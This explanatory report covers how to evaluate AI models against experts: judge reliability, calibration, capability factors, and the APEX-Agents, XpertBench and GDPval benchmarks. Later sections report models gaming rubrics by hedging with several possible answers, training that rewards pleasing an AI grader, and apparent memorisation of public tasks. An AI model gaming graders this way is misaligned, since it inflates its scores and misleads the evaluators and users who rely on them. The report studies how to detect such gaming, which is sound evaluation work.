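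Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. If both figures cover the same proofs, the model must have passed at least about 70% of those the experts failed. A grader this lenient is poor at finding bad proofs, even though it agrees with the experts about most good ones. A detailed rubric evidently doesn't make every model a strict grader. By late 2026 newer models had replaced all the graders in both studies, so current ones may be stricter.

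### Choosing the better answer

Earlier studies often asked the grader only which of two answers was better. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, gave 25 such choices to ten dietitians and another 25 to ten clinical psychologists. The answers came from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. GPT-4, the grader, agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, whereas the experts agreed with each other 75% and 72% of the time. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by four percentage points in each field, which is probably one more match out of 25.

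The experts' explanations identified harms that GPT-4 often overlooked. One psychologist, for example, called an answer harmful because it gave a likely diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 also tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts wanted short answers that a client could follow.

Since then, many evaluators have stopped asking graders for an overall preference and instead give them the expert's knowledge as written criteria, one at a time. Models have also improved, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. Ma and colleagues' results help separate the two because they tested the same graders on the same proofs with and without a marking scheme. GPT-4o's error was 1.83 with a scheme, close to the much stronger o3's 1.68 without one.

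There is no marking scheme for judging whether a research idea is promising. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time.

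The team therefore kept only the 92 pairs on which a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and gave scores at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with the labels an estimated 77% of the time, or 83% on the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals. Claude Fable 5 was the best model at 60%, and the others were close to chance. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

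The comparison may also favour the humans, because the researchers discussed and revised their scores, while each model judged alone. The 77% applies only to relatively clear cases, since the filtering removed most of the pairs that researchers disagreed about.

Much of Fable 5's trouble seems to come from focusing on how well each proposal answered its question about AI safety. The instructions said not to do this, but Baig and colleagues found that models did it anyway. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question right, worse than guessing. When the team removed the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points, so the team averaged over both orders.

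Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of agent work but scored near chance on TASTE. The test measures only agreement with the preferences of ten researchers, so a low score could mean poor judgement or just a different opinion.

### Shared blind spots

A model grader may miss an error because it would have made the same one. In the clinical study's pre-eclampsia case, all three models ruled out labetalol instead of weighing its benefits and risks. If the criterion had been "handles labetalol correctly", any of the three would probably have approved the others' answers. If the criterion requires the response to say that the drug is relatively contraindicated, the grader mostly just has to check whether the response says so. A criterion this specific supplies knowledge that the grader lacks, but it doesn't help with errors that the expert didn't think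 to list.

Using several graders is less of a safeguard when they make the same errors. If three graders each get 10% of criteria wrong, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when their errors are identical. Ismail and colleagues' recheck has this weakness, because a label went back to the clinician only if at least two models disputed it. If a clinician wrongly passed a response and the models shared the misconception, the label was not rechecked.

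Training can make the problem worse. A developer that trains a new model on a model grader's scores also rewards any fault the grader misses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but an evaluator can test for it by having experts grade some of the same responses. If a new model's lead shrinks or disappears in the experts' grades, the grader was probably rewarding something they don't value.

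### Calibrating the grader and rechecking its work

Before relying on a grader, an evaluator needs a calibration set, a sample of responses that experts have labelled without seeing any model's verdict. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a safety test for AI systems that act in the physical world, has a well-designed one. Two experts independently scored 400 responses from all the tested models. The team calculated agreement before the experts discussed their differences, then compared the graders' verdicts with the labels the experts settled on. Passes and failures were almost equally common, so a grader couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict.

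*EmbodiSafety* also reports how often graders passed a response that the experts had failed. On one of the test's two tracks, GPT-5 wrongly passed three of the 51 failures in the sample, a rate of 5.9%. With so few failures, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 16%. A calibration set needs plenty of failures to measure leniency well, however large it is overall.

The evaluator can use these error rates to correct a model's score. If the grader passes a share t of the criteria that experts consider met, and a share f of those they consider not met, then

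corrected share = (reported share − f) / (t − f)

Suppose t is 0.95 and f is 0.10. After correction, a reported score of 50% becomes 47%, and a reported 20% becomes 12%. The grader had overstated the stronger model's score by 3 points and the weaker model's by 8, which reduced the gap between them from 35 points to 30. The correction assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on both models' responses, so the evaluator should calculate t and f separately for each model if there are enough labels.

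To see how experts and language model graders could divide the work, suppose a tax firm wants to compare four models on 50 questions, grading each answer on 17 criteria. That requires 3,400 judgements, which would take about 113 hours at two minutes each.

1. Two advisers independently label 300 of the judgements, spread over all four models, and then settle their differences. This takes each of them ten hours plus the discussion.
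2. The evaluator tries graders from two developers on 200 of these labels and rewrites any criterion that the graders misread. The other 100 labels show whether the changes worked.
3. Both graders judge the remaining 3,100.
4. An adviser rechecks every critical criterion, every other judgement on which the graders disagree, and a random 100 of the rest, without seeing the graders' verdicts. If three of the 17 criteria are critical and the graders disagree on 8% of the others, this is about 850 judgements, or 28 hours.

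The total is around 50 hours, less than half the time one adviser would need to grade everything once. Most of the rechecking goes to the critical criteria, where a wrong verdict matters most. The random 100 are there to catch errors that both graders share on the less important criteria.

If the firm adds a fifth model, the advisers should label some of its answers too, because it may make mistakes that the earlier models did not. Seventy-five more judgements, the same number as for each earlier model, would take each adviser two and a half hours. The firm also needs to repeat the calibration when a developer updates one of the graders. It can reuse the old labels if it kept the responses and they have not leaked into the new grader's training data.

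## Working out what a measured gap means and whether it lasts

Suppose the tax firm's comparison shows that all four models fall well short of its advisers. Before acting on this, the firm would want to know whether a general ranking could have shown the same thing, whether the models or the test caused the shortfall, and whether next year's models will still have it.

### One general ability or several

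If models differed in only one general ability, a firm choosing between them would learn little from a field test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, make this assumption for the scale behind Epoch AI's capability index. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

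A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a steeper slope makes scores rise faster with capability around that point. On this scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77, o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.6 and a slope of 4, they would score 3%, 41% and 55%.

The team fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. The capability numbers also predict METR's "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time. They explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone.

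Ho and colleagues chose a single number for simplicity, and don't believe it captures everything a model can do. Some scores differ consistently from the predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that involves images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, tested the idea on a copy of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard from 6 July 2026. The copy covers 421 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) and twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work. Zhu used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain why many scores rise and fall together. With three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. A standard check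 against random data supported keeping only the first factor, and the four work benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own.

Newer models tend to be better at everything, which makes a single factor look stronger. After Zhu removed the trend over time, the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this fall is very uncertain, and its interval includes zero, but the general ranking may be less informative than the 74.5% suggests for a firm choosing between models released in the same month.

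Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For the work benchmarks, a plain average of the others explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. Using three factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), or about a sixth.

However, this improvement appeared only with linear methods, which add up weighted scores. With two tree-based methods, which split the models into groups by their scores, three factors predicted clearly worse than the average did. Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods because they predicted better, but the analysis plan hadn't specified a method. Only 96 of the 421 configurations had all twelve scores, which is a small sample for tree-based methods. The gain was at least as large on the eight benchmarks that don't imitate paid work. The study is therefore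 modest evidence that the models have more than one ability, but not that they have a separate professional one.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, analysed how 4,272 openly available models answered 13,232 multiple-choice questions in 56 MMLU subjects. In most subjects, the models came in nearly the same order as in the general ranking. The rank correlation was 0.993 for professional law and 0.988 for professional medicine, but only 0.697 for global facts and 0.442 for college mathematics.

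The highest of these figures partly reflect the method, which pulls each subject's ranking towards a common one unless the data support a different one. The raw scores are better evidence, and they also agree closely, with a median correlation of 0.916 between pairs of subjects. But about 98% of the models are community-made variants of a few older base models, so they may resemble one another more than today's leading models do.

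The ranking of models on a subject can also differ from the general ranking because the subject's questions are bad. Xie and colleagues found that about a fifth of the questions were useless for measuring a model's ability. Models got only 17% of these right on average, less than the 25% expected from blind guessing, so some of the answer keys are probably wrong. Professional law was one of the subjects with many such questions.

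The order of models can also change between professions. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on banking, consulting and legal work in January 2026. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 10 points on the consulting tasks but trailed it by 5 on the legal tasks. With 160 tasks per profession, the 5-point difference could be due to chance.

### How every model can miss the same step

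Correlations and factors describe differences between models, so they can't detect a weakness that all the models share. Suppose three models score 60%, 75% and 90% on a general test and 30%, 40% and 50% on a legal one. The correlation is exactly 1, but even the best model fails half of the legal test.

Suppose that 5 of the legal test's 100 points are for checking the filing deadline before the merits, and no model ever does this. Every model loses the same 5 points, so the ranking stays the same. Factor analysis would also miss the omission, because a criterion on which all the models score zero has no variation to analyse. In Ho and colleagues' formula, the omission would make the legal test look more difficult but would hardly change the estimates of the models' capabilities.

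In the clinical study with five cases, all three models similarly kept a diagnosis of heart failure despite a blood result that counted against it. Ranking the models would not have revealed this shared problem.

A general score is therefore a fairly good guide to which model to choose, but a poor one to whether that model can work without supervision. To find what a field test adds, an evaluator can sort the criteria by how many models met them and start with those that none did. If practitioners usually meet such a criterion, the models share a weakness. If practitioners miss it too, the criterion may cover something the field doesn't require.

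### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose the employment lawyer gives a model 100 old case files, and a partner would accept 40 of the model's letters of advice and 85 of the letters practising lawyers wrote on the same files. To find out why the model does worse, the lawyer can rerun the test several times, changing one thing from the original set-up each time. All the scores in the table are invented.

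| Change | Letters accepted (invented) | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | |
| Supply the statute in force at the time | 55 | The model lacked the text but can apply it |
| State the rule "establish the last day of employment first" | 62 | It can take the step but doesn't know that it should |
| Allow it to search for statutes | 42 | It doesn't search, or finds the wrong version |
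| Return each letter once with a reviewer's comment | 66 | It can correct errors that somebody else notices |
| Rewrite an ambiguous criterion and regrade the original letters | 48 | The test caused part of the gap |

A sensible first step is to repeat the test unchanged, because a model's answers vary. In the January results for APEX-Agents, GPT-5.2 completed 23% of the tasks on an average attempt. Over eight attempts, it completed 40% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. It could evidently do the 29% that it completed on some attempts but not all, so its failures on those tasks need not mean that it didn't know a statute or rule.

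Giving the model only the relevant article also reveals which article matters. To test knowledge alone, the lawyer could include the article among twenty others from the same statute. The superconductivity study's use of curated papers was a real example of this kind of rerun, though the systems also differed in other ways.

When stating the rule to the model, the lawyer should word it as she would for a trainee, without mentioning anything from the file. Any extra instruction might make a model more careful, so she can also try an irrelevant rule of the same length. If practising lawyers also do better with the rule, the task may have been unclear about what was required, in which case some of the gap comes from the test.

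**Allowing tools.** A model that has a search tool may not use it. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, September 2026) describes a revised version of the benchmark in which emails and other files contain conventions that the agent needs. Agents are told that such information may be there, but Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched the communications in only about 15% of their runs. When Kimi K3 did search, its success rate on a task was 29.7 points higher. The runs with a search may have differed in other ways, but most likely Kimi K3 can use the information and seldom looks for it. In that case, supplying the source would help much more than supplying the tool, as in the invented table.

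**Allowing revision.** METR warned that the models it tested had no chance to revise their code, whereas a human developer would have. The reviewer's comment should identify a problem without solving it, for example "the deadline looks wrong" rather than "the deadline is 14 March". The lawyer should also ask the model to check its letters without giving it any comments. If that alone raises the score to 60, most of the improvement came from the model's second look, which takes none of the reviewer's time.

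Rewriting the criterion needs no new answers, and it is best done first because it affects all the other scores. The partner must regrade the practising lawyers' letters as well as the model's. If the lawyers' score rises from 85 to 93 and the model's from 40 to 48, the test was too harsh on everyone and the gap is still 45 points.

The improvements in the table add up to 73, which would take the model from 40 to 113, an impossible score. They overlap because any one of several changes might be enough for a letter with the wrong deadline to pass. A final rerun with all the changes together shows how much of the gap remains.

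Small improvements may be chance. If n₁ letters newly pass after a change and n₂ newly fail, the standard error of the difference, counted in letters, is about

√(n₁ + n₂)

If 9 letters newly pass with the search tool and 7 newly fail, the improvement of 2 has a standard error of 4 and could easily be chance. If 25 newly pass with the rule and 3 newly fail, the improvement of 22 has a standard error of about 5 and is very unlikely to be chance.

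### APEX-Agents over one year

A gap can also close as developers release better models. Measuring how fast this happens requires scores from different dates on a test that hasn't changed, and these are surprisingly hard to find.

Mercor, which runs a marketplace for professional experts, published APEX-Agents in January 2026. Mercor's experts spent five to ten days acting out each of 33 projects, producing emails, spreadsheets and slides. They wrote 480 tasks that an agent can complete only by using these files. In one short task, the agent must calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio, taking the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from a dated report. The main score, Pass@1, is the average share of tasks on which a single attempt meets every criterion.

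| Time in 2026 | Version | Model | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Original | Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% |
| Middle of the year | Original | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.6% |
| Summer | Original | Claude Opus 5 | 43.5% |
| From September | 1.1 | Claude Opus 5 | 65.8% |
| September | 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% |
| Autumn | 1.1 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.5% |
| Late in the year | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% |

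The January scores may have been low partly because the experts could test draft tasks on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and then make the tasks harder. These three models scored 18.3% to 18.4%. The two leaders, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, were not used in this process. Their lead is consistent with a selection effect, though they may also have been better models.

Mercor's *Gemini 3.5 Flash tops all APEX-Agents leaderboards* reported a score of 49.6%, but Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* later reported a new leader with only 43.5%. This is probably because Mercor had removed some scores in between. In early July, it found that some models were listing several possible answers when the task called for one. The rubrics checked only whether the right information was present, so listing several answers usually raised a model's score.

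In version 1.1, released on 8 September, Mercor reduced the benchmark to 240 tasks and had experts audit them three times. It also added missing information to the files, replaced the model grader and told agents to commit to one answer. Bennett and colleagues say the clearer tasks raised scores overall. The step limit also appears to have fallen from 250 to 100, and Mercor warns that results obtained with a different limit may not be comparable.

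The rise in the best agents' scores from 24.0% to 75.5% therefore reflects both better models and a new version of the test. Claude Opus 5 has a score on both versions, so the 51.5-point rise can be roughly divided. On the original version, Opus 5 scored 19.5 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash. Opus 5 scored 22.3 points higher on the new version than on the original, and Sonnet 5.5, the leader in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, scored 9.7 points above that. So about 29 points came from better models and 22 from the new version, assuming that Mercor ran Opus 5 with similar settings both times.

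Even the smaller figure is fast progress for less than a year, and Gemini 4 Argon has since added 6.9 points on version 1.1, according to Mercor's *APEX newsletter*. If a firm had concluded from the January paper that agents couldn't do this kind of work, its conclusion would have been out of date by the autumn. Dependability is further behind, since even the most consistent leading model in September, GPT-6 Astra, completed 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts.

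Artificial Analysis runs its own implementation of the benchmark. Its *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark* page lists 59.1% for Qwen4 Max, the leader, and 47.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is close to Mercor's original figure. This agreement suggests that Mercor's measurements are sound, but it doesn't rule out hedging, which could have raised both Gemini scores.

Mercor has a commercial interest in the results. Its page *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* advertises more than 50,000 other tasks that developers can license, built by the same network of experts. Mercor could use low scores to argue that developers need such data, and rising scores to argue that the data work. It published the tasks, the rubrics and its testing software, so outsiders can check its claims. But the January release also included the experts' reference answers, and any developer could have trained on them since.

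### XpertBench and GDPval

*Xpertbench* (2026), which ByteDance's Seed team published in April, has 1,346 tasks from fields such as finance, law, education and medicine. The best of twelve models scored 66%, and the twelve averaged about 55%. The team asked its experts for tasks with low estimated pass rates and then kept those that challenged leading models, so the 66% doesn't measure how much ordinary professional work a model can do.

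On XpertBench, GPT-5.4 scored 84.65% in finance and 42.84% in science and engineering. The two fields have different tasks and rubrics, so these scores don't show that the model is half as good at engineering. Different models did best in different fields, which is more informative. GPT-5.4 was far ahead in finance, and Claude Opus 4.6 was strong in law and the humanities. ByteDance, which ran the tests, develops competing models. No later scores on the same tasks appear to have been published, so XpertBench can't yet show whether the gap is closing.

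GDPval has many more scores, but on different scales. OpenAI, which sells some of the models tested on it, released it in September 2025 with tasks from 44 occupations. Artificial Analysis compares pairs of models' work and converts the results into Elo ratings, which show how often one model's work beats another's. The ratings would stay the same if every model improved equally, and a high rating doesn't mean that an employer would accept the work.

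Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* describes a different procedure. Mercor leaves out seven GDPval tasks, has Gemini 3 Flash Preview grade the other 213, and reports a mean score, which is 85.6% for Claude Opus 5. That figure can't be put on the same trend line as an Elo rating or a score from human graders.

### When the rubric becomes the reward

Developers can also use an expert rubric to train a model. The model writes several responses to a task, a grader scores them against the rubric, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Vidgen and colleagues note that the share of criteria met can be more useful for training than a pass-or-fail score, because it rewards partial progress.

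Training can raise scores a lot. In a post on Backlist's *@mercor_ai* (2026), Mercor reports that training on APEX-Agents took OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 5% to 25%. The best model in January scored 24.0%. Mercor doesn't say in the post whether the 25% comes from tasks the model had not trained on, so we can't tell whether this small open model had become as good an analyst as January's leader.

Suppose a rubric for the employment lawyer's letters rewards "states the deadline and its legal basis". A model can learn to work out deadlines, which would also help with new files. It can also learn that letters with a bold "Deadline" heading, a date and an article number tend to score well. Both raise the score, and a grader that checks only whether the letter has a date and an article number can't tell which one the model learned.

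A model can raise its score a lot by hedging, without getting better at the task. Suppose a valuation task has four criteria, and for each one the agent finds two equally plausible figures, one of them correct. If it picks one at random each time, it meets all four criteria with a probability of (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. If it lists both figures every time, it passes any rubric that checks only for the right answer. Bennett and colleagues don't say how models learned to hedge, but training on such rubrics would reward it.

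A well-tested grader doesn't protect against this. In January, the benchmark's grader matched the experts' labels on 98.5% of 747 judgements. It was good at recognising whether an answer contained the right figure, but the rubric had no check for a wrong figure alongside it. An evaluator relying on the 98.5% would have missed the problem in July.

Mercor's new grader gives no credit for hedged answers. Some older models lost more than 20% on Pass@1 compared with a grader that ignored hedging, even though the instructions had warned against it. Most newer leading models lost nothing, so hedging doesn't explain their high scores on version 1.1.

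In a sample that Mercor's researchers labelled by hand, the stricter grader also wrongly rejected more of the criteria that responses had met, 8.0% compared with 5.3% before. If tasks still have about four criteria and the errors were independent, a perfect agent would pass only 0.92⁴, or 72%, of tasks. Gemini 4 Argon scored 82.4%, so across the whole benchmark the errors must be rarer or concentrated in fewer tasks. Still, grader errors may account for part of the remaining gap.

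### Fresh tasks and new graders

A model that has learned a skill should do about as well on new tasks of the same kind. Mercor has added newly written tasks to several public benchmarks and published scores for both the original and the new tasks. The table shows its 2026 results for GDPval.

| Model | Public tasks | With Mercor's new tasks | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
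| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

All five models did worse, but the new tasks may be harder. Mercor doesn't show that the two sets of tasks are equally difficult, and it sells tasks like these, so it benefits if public scores look inflated.

The differences between the models' falls in score are better evidence. Fable 5 has the lowest score of the five models on the public tasks and the highest on the new ones. Harder tasks may explain its fall of 13 points, but Gemini 3.7 Flash's score fell 14 points more. Gemini may have learned the public tasks or very similar ones, or Fable 5 may cope better with harder tasks.

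The pattern is even stronger on BrowseComp, which tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash score 86.6% and 85.8% on the public questions but 73.0% and 48.2% on Mercor's extended version. On software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Mercor found that Opus 5 fell from 93.5% to 82.0% and Opus 4.8 from 88.5% to 63.3%. A buyer who looked only at the public scores would have thought the models in each pair were much closer than they are on the new material.

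An evaluator can check whether new tasks are as hard as the public ones by giving both sets to practitioners who have seen neither. The evaluator can also test an older model whose training ended before the public tasks appeared. If the practitioners do equally well on both sets, and so does the older model, a newer model's lower score on the new tasks is probably due to its familiarity with the public ones.

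Testing whether a model has learned to please the grader requires graders who judge differently, preferably experts who haven't seen the rubric and decide only whether they would accept the work. Fresh tasks don't reveal the problem, because the habits that pleased the original grader work on them too. The table shows how the two checks fit together, using invented scores for a model before and after training on a rubric.

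| Tasks | Original model grader (invented) | Experts without the rubric (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 20% → 60% | 20% → 45% |
| Fresh | 20% → 50% | 20% → 35% |

The developer would announce an improvement of 40 points. Ten of those points disappear on fresh tasks, whoever grades them, so they came from learning the particular tasks. Another 15 disappear when experts replace the model grader, so they came from learning what that grader rewards. The other 15 remain on fresh tasks graded by experts, and are the best estimate of how much better the model has become at the work.

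The experts should also say why they rejected work that the model grader accepted. If they keep giving the same reason, such as that a letter states three possible deadlines, the evaluator can add a penalty for it to the rubric. The developer may then train on that criterion as well, so the next comparison will again need new tasks.
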